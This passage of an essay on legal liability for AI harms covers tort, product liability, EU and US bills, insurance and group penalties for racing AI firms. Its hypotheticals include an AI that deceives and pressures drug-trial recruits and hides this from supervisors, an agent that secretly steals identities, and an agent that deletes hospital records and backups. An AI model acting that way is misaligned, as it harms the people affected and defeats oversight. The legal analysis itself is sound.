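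The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019, eight months after prosecutors had cleared Uber. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed. The car's sensors had detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and cut the staff in each car from two to one.

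The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the driver's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company that built it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the driver had a job people do badly. Attention drifts when a machine nearly always works, and people trust machines even when they have reason not to. In a 2016 experiment, a robot that had malfunctioned earlier guided participants through a simulated fire, and every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. The pilots of a Sriwijaya Air flight that crashed in 2021 did not notice for several minutes that the automatic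 throttle was faulty. Htin would treat a company as negligent if it relied on a human supervisor without designing the system around what people can do.

This argument is convincing against Uber but weaker as a defence of the driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone. Drifting attention is hard to avoid, but the driver chose to stream the show. An attentive driver would probably have stopped or swerved in time, and working emergency brakes would probably also have prevented the death. Unlike in the five-firm race, each failure was therefore probably a but-for cause, and convicting the driver did not require excusing Uber.

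Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family. It also resumed testing in December 2018 with two employees in each car and emergency braking switched on. Uber made these changes well before the driver was charged, and they addressed failures that convicting the driver could not have fixed.

### Does blame keep people quiet?

In all four cases, the best evidence was trading data, loan checks, fire tests or software logs that existed before anyone was looking for a culprit. Companies under suspicion often hold such records, and investigators need the companies' staff to explain them, but people who expect to be punished have a reason not to help.

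Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from legal blame. Under an international agreement, the sole purpose of a safety investigation into an air accident is to prevent another one. US law also keeps the safety board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Police and prosecutors can still build their own case, but they can't simply adopt the safety investigators' conclusions.

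Grenfell shows why investigators sometimes need such a separation. In early 2020 several witnesses from companies involved in the tower's refurbishment threatened not to answer the inquiry's questions in case they incriminated themselves. The attorney general promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's oral evidence to the inquiry against that witness, and the hearings went ahead. The promise did not cover documents, so prosecutors could still use emails and test records.

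Research on reporting systems suggests that fear of punishment discourages people from reporting mistakes. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment for honest mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to nearly 1,000, though the promise can't explain the whole increase because reporting had also become compulsory. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, the management researcher Amy Edmondson found more reported drug errors where nurses thought that colleagues and managers would not hold mistakes against them, apparently because those nurses were more willing to admit errors and not because they were more careless.

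These studies concern honest mistakes by individual workers. They are much less relevant to a company that has rigged a fire test, which would probably stay silent under a no-blame system too. Once investigators have caught someone, the threat of punishment can get them to disclose what they know. Sarao explained spoofing to the government while facing up to 380 years in prison, and Rakoff's method of working up from junior staff relies on the same pressure. Protection is therefore most useful for getting people to report problems that nobody else has noticed, and prosecution for getting them to talk about problems that investigators have already found.

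Htin proposes requiring AI companies to report major failures and near-misses to a central database. Once a failure was in the database, other developers would have a duty to guard against it and could no longer claim that it was unforeseeable. This would make negligence much easier to prove, but it would also give companies a reason to describe their failures as vaguely as possible. A legislature could reduce that problem by barring claimants from using a company's report against it but still letting them use the underlying logs and test results.

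## What civil liability of AI companies can and cannot reach

People who sue an AI company for damages need more than evidence such as logs and test results. They must have suffered an injury that the law recognises and be entitled to sue over it. They must show that the company was careless or its product defective, unless the law makes the company liable without either, and they must connect the injury to the company's conduct or product. The company must also be able to pay, and the judgment must come soon enough to be useful.

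Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its patient database. The agent wrongly classifies most of the files as duplicates and deletes them, along with the backups. Restoring them costs $10 million, and a patient nearly dies after a penicillin injection because her doctors can no longer see that she is allergic to it. The table compares this accident with an unplanned loss of control that results from millions of lawful and mostly welcome purchases.

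| What a claim needs | The deleted hospital records | The slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised injury | Yes for the patient, less certain for the hospital | No |
| Someone entitled to sue | The patient and the hospital | Nobody in particular, because everyone loses |
| Carelessness, a defect or strict liability | Open to dispute | The products mostly do what buyers want |
| Causation | The agent's logs may prove it | No firm's restraint would have changed the result |
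| A defendant able to pay | Depends on its assets and insurance | Money would not restore the influence |
| A judgment in time | Late, but still useful | Probably too late |

### A loss that is not an injury

A claim for the gradual loss of income or influence to AI fails at the first step, because the law does not treat every loss as an injury. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school in the town and forced them to lower their fees. They had lost money, but the court ruled against them because the rival was free to compete. An accountant whose clients move to a cheaper AI service is in the same position today. A citizen whose government no longer depends on her work has lost political influence, which is more important than income, but she can still vote, and courts don't award damages for having less influence.

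Tort law, which covers most claims for injuries outside a contract, deals mainly with harm to people and property. It is poorly suited to societal harms that take neither form, such as election interference, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is much more optimistic about tort law but accepts this limit and calls such harms "legally noncompensable".

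A legislature could create a right to sue over lost influence, but the claim would still face the other obstacles. American federal courts generally won't hear a complaint that the plaintiff shares with the whole public. Many claimants would have bought the products themselves and found that they worked. A loss of influence might also take decades to become obvious, while European product liability law gives an injured person three years to sue after discovering the damage and its source, and normally no more than ten years in all.

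Companies remain liable for ordinary wrongs, such as lying to customers or releasing an agent that wipes a hospital's records. Lawsuits over these wrongs could make AI safer without slowing people's loss of influence to it. They might speed up that loss, since a hospital or a ministry will delegate more to an AI system that rarely fails and comes with insurance.

### Carelessness, defects and dynamite

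The hospital's accident involves much more familiar law. To win in negligence, the patient must show that the company behind the agent failed to take reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a developer could plausibly be liable if its model pursued an innocent goal in a harmful way that nobody intended, because the danger was at least arguably foreseeable. Courts treat breaking a safety statute or ignoring an industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness, so the patient's lawyers would look for a test that other developers ran and this developer skipped. The hospital could sue too, but negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. The hospital's contract with the supplier probably also limits what it can recover.

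In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) thinks negligence law holds developers to too low a standard. If a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer took the usual precautions but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. If nobody knows how to make an agent reliably safe, a company can follow every established practice and still release something dangerous.

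Negligence law can also discourage companies from investigating risks, because a written warning may later help a claimant prove that the company knew of the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could require risk assessments and treat them as evidence of care.

In a product liability case, the court looks mainly at the product, although American rules on design and warnings often resemble negligence. The first dispute is whether software is a product. In 2024, American courts usually held that it was not, unless it came inside a physical object. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over her son's suicide, treating a companion chatbot as a product at least for defects in the app's design.

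The lawsuit *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* also uses product liability. The plaintiff says an AI chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) notes that she sued only the company that made the tool, and neither named nor identified the users. She therefore doesn't have to find many anonymous people, but the company will probably argue that the users caused the harm.

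The strictest rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, its owner must pay, however strong the cage was. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would apply the same rule to creating powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can remove it, and how useful and how common the activity is. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which helps Weil's argument, but courts rarely add to the list. They also tend not to apply the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it, though this objection is weaker for an AI agent that still runs on its developer's servers.

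Weil also helped design a narrower rule, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, a victim would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable even if it had taken every known precaution. If the tort requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had that state of mind whenever it would infer the same from similar conduct by a human. The bill would fill much of the gap that Krook finds in criminal law, though with damages rather than punishment.

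### Europe's rules from December 9

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

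The patient could claim under these rules, but the hospital couldn't, because only individuals can. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, though the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software sold between businesses therefore falls largely outside the regime.

The directive makes the patient's case easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

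The company also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This could matter a great deal for AI, because developers don't fully understand their own models. But the directive's explanatory introduction, in the version published by the Council of the European Union, says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile this statement with the defence, for example when nobody could have predicted an agent's behaviour in detail but everyone knew that agents of its type were unpredictable.

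According to the same introduction, purely economic loss should not by itself lead to liability. The accountant who lost her clients to AI would therefore have no claim under the directive, and neither would the citizen with less influence.

The rules may not take effect everywhere on time, because each country has to write them into its own law. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Britain is considering similar changes, but its Law Commission doesn't expect to make final recommendations until late 2027.

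A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped the hospital by making it easier for businesses as well as individuals to prove fault and causation in claims over AI. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 during a wider retreat from regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

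### What Congress has proposed

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, despite many proposals from American politicians, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI developers nationwide and let individuals and attorneys general sue in federal court.

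Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 goes further and covers financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). That could help the hospital recover its $10 million, but it would do less for the accountant, because the AI service in that case worked properly.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, focuses on hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Hawley gave the example of an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room. The bill might not cover an agent the hospital itself had let into its database, because hacking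 normally means access or damage that the owner has not authorised.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The patient is such a third party, since she never agreed to use the agent and had no chance to choose a safer one.

Other drafts would limit what the states can do. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft under negotiation in the Senate would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a House draft, released in June, that would override state laws specifically about developing AI models but keep laws of general application. Under that wording, ordinary negligence law should still apply, but a state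 law making AI developers strictly liable might not.

### Several companies and one injury

Often more than one company is at fault. Suppose a court finds that the business that built the hospital's agent was 50% responsible for the $10 million loss, the developer of the underlying model 20% and the company that managed the backups 30%. The business that built the agent is bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share, the hospital would receive $5 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full $10 million from either of the other two.

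Joint and several liability gives a developer a reason to check that the businesses using its model are careful and insured. But the developer may have to pay all the damages even if it was only 20% to blame, and many American states have restricted the rule for this reason. The European directive applies the rule to everyone it makes liable for the same damage, and Blackburn's draft applies it where developer and user both contributed.

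Joint liability could even discourage the five AI firms from hurrying, if courts compensated the harm and accepted all the firms as causes of it. Five firms sharing a bill of 100 would each pay 20 for a gain of 4, and a firm that knew two others were hurrying would not want to be the third. But joint liability only determines who pays for an injury that a court has already found, and it can't turn lost influence into damages that the firms could owe.

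### When the company cannot pay

Joint liability doesn't help if every defendant is poor or the damage is enormous. A company can then be judgment-proof, like a group of AI agents whose bond is too small. Suppose a firm with assets of 20 could spend 5 on precautions to remove a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100. The public would want the firm to take them, but the firm can lose at most 20, so its expected cost from the harm is only 2 and it saves money by doing nothing. Strict liability wouldn't change this calculation, because the firm still couldn't pay more than it has.

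The largest AI developers could pay damages over one hospital's records, but not for a disaster that killed a million people, and nobody could sue if a catastrophe destroyed the legal system. Weil observes that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the firm had to insure the full 100, an insurer would charge at least 10 if the firm skipped the precautions and very little if it took them, so the firm would spend the 5 on precautions. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't release its system.

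Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap what they will pay and may be unable to price unprecedented catastrophes. If they can't, compulsory insurance would in effect ban the riskiest models. Weil might accept that result, but it would be more honest for a legislature to vote on the ban directly.

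Insurance also can't replace liability, because a liability policy pays only what the company legally owes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) sorts risks by how complex they are and how slowly they unfold. Insurers are already testing policies for chatbot errors, where it is fairly easy to identify the victims and measure their losses. The hardest harms to insure are slow, diffuse and complex, such as environmental decline or an unplanned loss of control.

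### Charging for disasters that nearly happened

Weil's more original idea is to make companies pay for a catastrophe before it happens, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. He imagines an AI system recruiting people for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough willing volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A system that was better at waiting for an opportunity could have done far more damage.

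Suppose the jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

Awards of this size deter companies enough only if near misses are common. A company deciding whether to release the system knows that it will pay the $2 billion only if a near miss happens and someone sues. For the expected awards to equal the expected harm from a catastrophe, there would have to be about 500 near misses for every catastrophe. If there were ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, and the company would probably be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that ten would be too few to deal with the most extreme risks, and that other approaches may be necessary if near misses are rare.

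Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to large awards without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes basing the award largely on how closely the small harm is connected to the large risk, so that a company pays most when preventing one would also help prevent the other. This is sensible, but it gives the jury a second difficult number to estimate, in addition to the probability of catastrophe. The award already depends heavily on that probability. A jury that put it at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks before an accident has provided any evidence.

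American law is also a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI accidents. Weil points out that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but they can't change the federal constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. The Court also held in 2007 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include most victims of an imagined catastrophe. A fine paid to the government would avoid some of these problems, but it would fall outside tort law.

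### Is ordinary law enough?

Others, such as Dickinson (2026) in *Law Proofing the Future*, argue that existing law needs little help because general rules on fraud, contracts and injuries have coped with new technologies before. Laws written for one technology tend to date quickly, and large companies tend to influence them in their own favour. This is a good argument for letting courts decide the hospital's case under familiar principles, but it is much less persuasive for catastrophes. Courts improve the law by deciding cases, and a society may not get to learn from a second catastrophe.

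Van der Merwe and colleagues also value ordinary tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. One of their reasons is that the threat of damages is a poor deterrent for overconfident companies. If ten developers each assess their own model and the most optimistic one releases first, that company may simply have underestimated the risk the most. A rule that requires every developer to run the same tests doesn't depend on a company's own judgment of its model.

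They also point out that most claims settle without producing any new law, and that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Weil answers that companies change their behaviour when they expect to be liable, so a legislature should announce strict liability before accidents happen. This could work for accidents like the hospital's, where a company can predict what it would owe.

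Announcing the rule early wouldn't help when one company harms the public by putting pressure on another. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up. OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care, and its next system injures someone. The victim could sue OpenAI, but Weil doesn't think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable, even though Meta's decision made the injury more likely.

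## Penalties that depend on a group's total result

Under a group penalty, every member of a group pays an amount that depends on the group's total result, not on that member's conduct. If a legislature charged both Meta and OpenAI for what the industry did as a whole, it wouldn't have to work out how much Meta contributed to OpenAI's accident.

Economists developed these penalties to deal with pollution from farms. Fertiliser and pesticides wash off many fields into the same river. An inspector can easily measure the pollution in the water, but tracing how much came from each farm would be very expensive. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every suspected farm according to the total pollution in the river. The proposal appeared as a journal article in 1988, and economists now call the charge an ambient tax.

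The regulator sets a target for the river. If pollution exceeds it, each farm pays a fixed rate for every unit of the excess, and if pollution falls below it, each farm receives a subsidy at the same rate. Weather also affects pollution, so a farm may have to pay after a wet month even though it did nothing wrong. But cutting its own runoff lowers its expected bill, and the farmer can choose the cheapest way to do that.

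### Charging everyone for everything

Suppose five firms pollute a lake. A firm that emits *x* units earns 10*x* − *x*²/2, so the next unit earns it about 10 − *x*. Each unit does 4 in damage to people living nearby. If pollution is free, each firm emits 10 units, the point where another unit would earn it nothing. The best result for firms and residents combined is for each firm to stop at 6 units, where the next unit is worth 4 to the firm and does 4 in damage.

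Billing the firms for the damage in equal shares hardly changes their behaviour. A firm that emits one more unit pays only a fifth of the extra damage, or 0.8, and the other four pay the rest. It therefore stops increasing its emissions only when 10 − *x* equals 0.8, at 9.2 units.

Now suppose each firm pays the full 4 on every unit in the lake, whoever emitted it. Emitting one more unit costs a firm 4, so it stops at 6. The regulator achieves the best result without measuring any firm's emissions, but the penalties are far too high. The lake contains 30 units, so each firm pays 120, and together they pay 600 for damage of 120. Since each firm earns only 42 from its production, it would rather close.

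The regulator can fix this by charging only for pollution above a target of 30. If every firm emits 6, nobody pays. A firm that went up to 7 would earn an extra 3.5 but would raise the total to 31 and have to pay 4, so each firm stays at 6.

| Rule | Units per firm | Damage | Total paid by firms | Firms' earnings minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| Damage split equally | 9.2 | 184 | 184 | 64.4 |
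| Each firm pays 4 on every unit in the lake | 6 | 120 | 600 | 90 |
| Each firm pays 4 on every unit above 30 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 90 |

The charge is still unfair to careful firms when another firm pollutes too much. If one firm emits 10 while the other four keep to 6, the total is 34 and every firm owes 16. The offender gains only 8 from the extra pollution, so the charge should deter it, but the other four are charged for something they didn't do.

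According to Segerson, the regulator also needs to know the cost of reducing pollution, the damage pollution does and the effect of each farm's precautions on the river to set the tax. The regulator therefore has to study the farms beforehand, although it doesn't have to watch them every day once the tax is in place.

### Why the payments can't equal the damage

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that when nobody can observe what each member of a group did, no way of splitting the bill can make the firms together pay for exactly the damage they do and still give each firm the right incentive.

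Holmström was writing about people who work together and share the proceeds. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains the proof. If output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. In a team of five, if one member's slacking reduces output by 4, each member must lose about 4, or about 20 altogether. But however the members divide what they produce, a fall of 4 in output can reduce their combined pay by only 4.

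The lake has the same problem. To have the right incentive, each of the five firms must face a charge of 4 for an extra unit, so together they must face 20 for a unit that does 4 of damage. Ordinary damages are meant to equal the victim's loss, so if a court can't tell who was careful, no division of that loss will give every defendant the right incentive. Market-share liability has this weakness because a company with 30% of sales that makes its product safer keeps only 30% of the resulting saving in damages.

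The extra money has to go to someone outside the group. In Holmström's case this could be an owner who doesn't do the work, and with pollution it is the government. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out two difficulties. After a bad result, the members would like to cancel the contract and share the money among themselves. The outsider can stop them, but benefits if the team fails. A government that depended on revenue from an ambient tax would have a similar conflict of interest.

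Rasmusen also found an exception to Holmström's result. If people dislike risk enough, or the punishments can be large enough, a rule can deter slacking without sending any money outside the group. One such rule punishes a randomly chosen member after a bad result and divides the proceeds among the others. Rasmusen calls this a "scapegoat" contract, and shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one randomly chosen member, works in more cases. So a rule can deter people without punishing the person who slacked, which is a good reason not to judge legal rules by deterrence alone.

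### Who pays for the race?

Every unit of pollution in the lake does some damage, so a firm above the target always lowers its own bill by cutting back. But in the race between the five AI firms, the public loses 100 if at least three firms hurry, and no more if the fourth and fifth hurry too.

Suppose the law makes the firms pay the 100. It could split the bill among all five, whatever they did, or only among those that hurried. The table shows how much a firm gains or loses under each rule, including the 4 it earns by hurrying.

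| How many of the other four hurry | Split among all five: firm hurries | Split among all five: firm tests | Split among those that hurried: firm hurries | Split among those that hurried: firm tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 2 | −16 | 0 | −29.3 | 0 |
| 3 | −16 | −20 | −21 | 0 |
| 4 | −16 | −20 | −16 | 0 |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no firm can do better by changing only its own choice. When all five firms share the bill, one stable outcome is that they all hurry. Each loses 16, but a firm that tested instead would lose 20, because it would still owe its share and would give up the gain of 4 from hurrying. Another stable outcome is that exactly two hurry. Either would lose its gain of 4 by stopping, and a third firm that joined them would gain 4 but owe 20.

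If only the firms that hurried share the bill, a firm can avoid paying by testing, even if the other four hurry. So it is no longer stable for all five to hurry, and the only stable outcomes have exactly two firms hurrying. A court would create this rule if it held the careless firms jointly liable and they divided the loss equally.

The rule doesn't determine which of the ten possible pairs of firms will hurry. Every firm wants to be in the pair, and they have to decide without talking. If they all choose at random with the same odds, hurrying and testing are equally attractive when each firm hurries about 16% of the time. Three or more would then hurry about 3% of the time, so even the better rule doesn't guarantee safety.

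A bigger penalty doesn't fix the rule that charges everyone. If each firm had to pay 1,000 instead of 20, all five hurrying would still be stable, because no firm could escape the penalty by testing alone. The regulator could instead copy the ambient tax and charge every firm 5 for each firm beyond the second that hurried. If all five hurried, each would owe 15. A firm that tested instead would give up 4 but cut its bill from 15 to 10, so it would test. The same reasoning applies until only two firms are hurrying.

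These rules require different information. To divide the cost of the harm among all the firms, the government needs only a list of them and proof of the harm. The ambient version requires a count of the firms that hurried, and charging only those firms requires knowing which ones they were. The difference between counting firms and identifying them is big for farm runoff but probably small for AI, since a regulator that can count untested releases can almost certainly tell which firms made them. It could then fine those firms directly, without waiting for a disaster.

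A group penalty also works only if its members realise that they can affect the total. In a city with a million drivers, each would reasonably treat a charge based on the city's total smog as a fixed cost and keep driving. Most businesses that replace staff with AI would treat a charge based on how much influence society had lost overall the same way, even if someone found a way to measure that loss.

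### What happened in the laboratory

Since governments have rarely tried ambient taxes, economists have mostly tested them on volunteers who play polluters for money. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2002), in *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, compared three schemes from Segerson's proposal: the tax and subsidy, a fixed penalty that everyone pays when the group misses its target, and the tax and subsidy combined with that penalty. In half the sessions, the players could talk freely but couldn't make binding promises.

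When players couldn't talk, groups facing the tax and subsidy met the target, although individual players often didn't choose the right amount. Groups facing the fixed penalty or the combination missed the target. When players could talk, the fixed penalty and the combination worked much better, but the tax and subsidy led to what Vossler and colleagues call "gross overcompliance".

The lake example shows why talking could have such different effects. Suppose every firm pays a fixed penalty of 10 if the total exceeds 30. If all five emit 6, none wants to emit more, because going up to 10 would earn it 8 and cost it the penalty of 10. But if all five emit 10, none wants to cut back alone, because even if it shut down, the others would emit 40 and it would still owe the penalty. Firms that can talk can agree to cut to 6 together, and then none has a reason to break the agreement.

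Under the tax and subsidy, each one-unit reduction by a firm saves or earns every firm 4, or 20 for the group, and never costs the firm that makes it more than 10. If the five firms could agree, they would therefore stop polluting altogether. Each would give up earnings of 42 and collect a subsidy of 120, so the public would pay 600 in total for an improvement worth 120.

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found a similar pattern with two other versions of the tax. Emissions were close to the best level when players couldn't communicate and considerably below it when they could. They also showed that rescaling the tax can correct this, for example by dividing the rate by the number of firms. In the lake example, each firm would then pay 0.8 for every unit above 30. Firms acting as a group would count the combined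 charge of 4 and emit 6 each, but firms acting separately would emit 9.2 each.

The regulator therefore has to know whether the firms are cooperating, which they may prefer to hide. Millock and Salanié, in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, found that an ambient tax is severely limited without this knowledge. They suggest offering a low group tax to firms that cooperate and paying to monitor the others individually.

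Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016), in *Nonpoint source pollution*, tested the divided tax on 192 students in Strasbourg, in groups of eight. A selfish player would choose 19 units, but the group did best if each player chose 8. Full cooperation would raise each player's earnings from 756 points a round to 1,044. Players cut emissions when they had free three-minute online discussions every four rounds. Emissions fell by less when discussion cost each player 200 points, even though four rounds of full cooperation would have earned each player an extra 1,152. When players voted on whether to pay for a discussion, they were less likely to choose an expensive one, but groups that chose to talk cut emissions about as much as those that talked for free.

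In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer later tested whether a fairer penalty would cost more. They gave players a farm subsidy and reduced it when the group polluted too much. This worked as well as an ambient tax and brought pollution close to the best level. In another version, players who bought a cleaner technology kept their subsidy even if the group polluted too much. More players bought the technology and total pollution was about the same, but reducing pollution cost more because some players could have cut their emissions more cheaply in other ways.

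The subsidy version also has a weakness that resembles the judgment-proof problem, because a farm can't lose more than its whole subsidy. Suppose each of the five lake firms received a subsidy of 20 and lost 4 for every unit of total emissions above 30. Each would lose the whole subsidy once the total reached 35. If every firm emitted 10, the total would be 50, and a firm that cut its own emissions to zero would still lose its whole subsidy because the total would only fall to 40.

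Students in a laboratory may not behave like firms, but *Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms* (Suter and Vossler, 2014) also tested the tax on dairy farmers in New York State. Groups generally met their target, though small firms tended to pollute less than their share and large firms more. An earlier experiment, *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* (Suter, Vossler and Poe, 2009), also found that the mix of firm sizes changed the group's decisions, contrary to the theory. AI companies also differ greatly in size, so a group target might let the largest do less than their share.

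Ambient taxes got their good results in games where one player's restraint reduces everyone's bill. In the AI race, the harm arrives all at once when the third firm hurries, so the fixed penalty is the closer comparison. That penalty failed when players couldn't talk to each other.

### Turtles and sugar cane

Fisheries provide some of the clearest examples of group penalties outside the laboratory. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson, 2022) describes limits on a fleet's total catch, or on the number of protected animals the fleet may catch by accident. When the fleet reaches the limit, the fishery normally closes for the rest of the season.

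Hawaii's swordfish boats have worked under such a limit for sea turtles. In March 2006 they reached their limit of 17 loggerhead turtles, and the government closed the fishery for the rest of the year. The closure applied even to boats that had caught no turtles. A shared limit can also give each boat a reason to fish quickly, before the others use up the allowance.

Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) cite Florida's Everglades Forever Act as a law that ties changes in a tax rate to an environmental result. The act imposes a per-acre tax on farmland south of Lake Okeechobee, much of it planted with sugar cane. Landowners could avoid planned increases if the area as a whole cut its phosphorus runoff by more than a quarter. This was probably easier to accept than a pure ambient tax because a good group result lowered a tax that farmers already had to pay.

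*Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) analyses a policy that lets farmers meet a pollution target voluntarily but threatens them with an ambient tax if they fail. The threat can be enough, so the government may never have to collect the tax. However, if the tax applies only to future pollution, some farmers may leave the work to others, or the group may miss the target. The government can design the tax so that meeting the target is the only stable outcome, but only if the tax also covers the period in which the farmers failed. Legislatures rarely impose taxes retroactively, so this version may be harder to pass.

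### Making AI firms pay for a rival's disaster

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one of the companies building the most advanced AI caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would have to cover the rest. The proposal is based on the American system for failed insurers, in which a state's other insurance companies contribute to paying the failed company's customers.

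Friedman wants to make more money available to victims and to weaken the race between developers. Elon Musk, whom Friedman quotes, said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". By the same reasoning, if all five firms are hurrying and will split the bill regardless of what they did, none has a reason to slow down alone. Friedman hopes that companies will start watching one another if they have to pay for one another's disasters.

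The best argument for Friedman's rule is that it gives a firm's rivals a reason to prevent harm that the firm itself would not prevent. The judgment-proof firm with assets of 20 wouldn't spend 5 to remove a 10% chance of causing a harm of 100, because its own expected loss is only 2. The rule doesn't change that, but if the firm has four rivals, they now have a 10% chance of owing the remaining 80. Their combined expected loss is 8, so they would gain by pressing the firm to take the precautions, or even by paying for them. Without the rule, the victims would bear the 80 and the rivals would have little reason to care.

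However, each watchdog would prefer to free-ride on the others. If the four rivals share the 80 equally, each has an expected loss of only 2, so none would spend 5 to solve the problem alone.

Friedman suggests that the companies could set up a mutual insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done. The fund could require basic safety standards and offer more cover to members that exceeded them. A careless firm would have a reason to join because it might have to pay for a rival's disaster, and the fund could insist on inspecting it first. The companies might also share tools for making AI systems safer, since an accident at any of them could cost the rest money. *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy* (Kotchen and Segerson, 2020) found that when a group policy requires coordination, its success depends on whether the group has or can create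 ways to organise and enforce that coordination. Leading AI developers are few and know a lot about one another's work, so they have a better chance of coordinating than a thousand farms.

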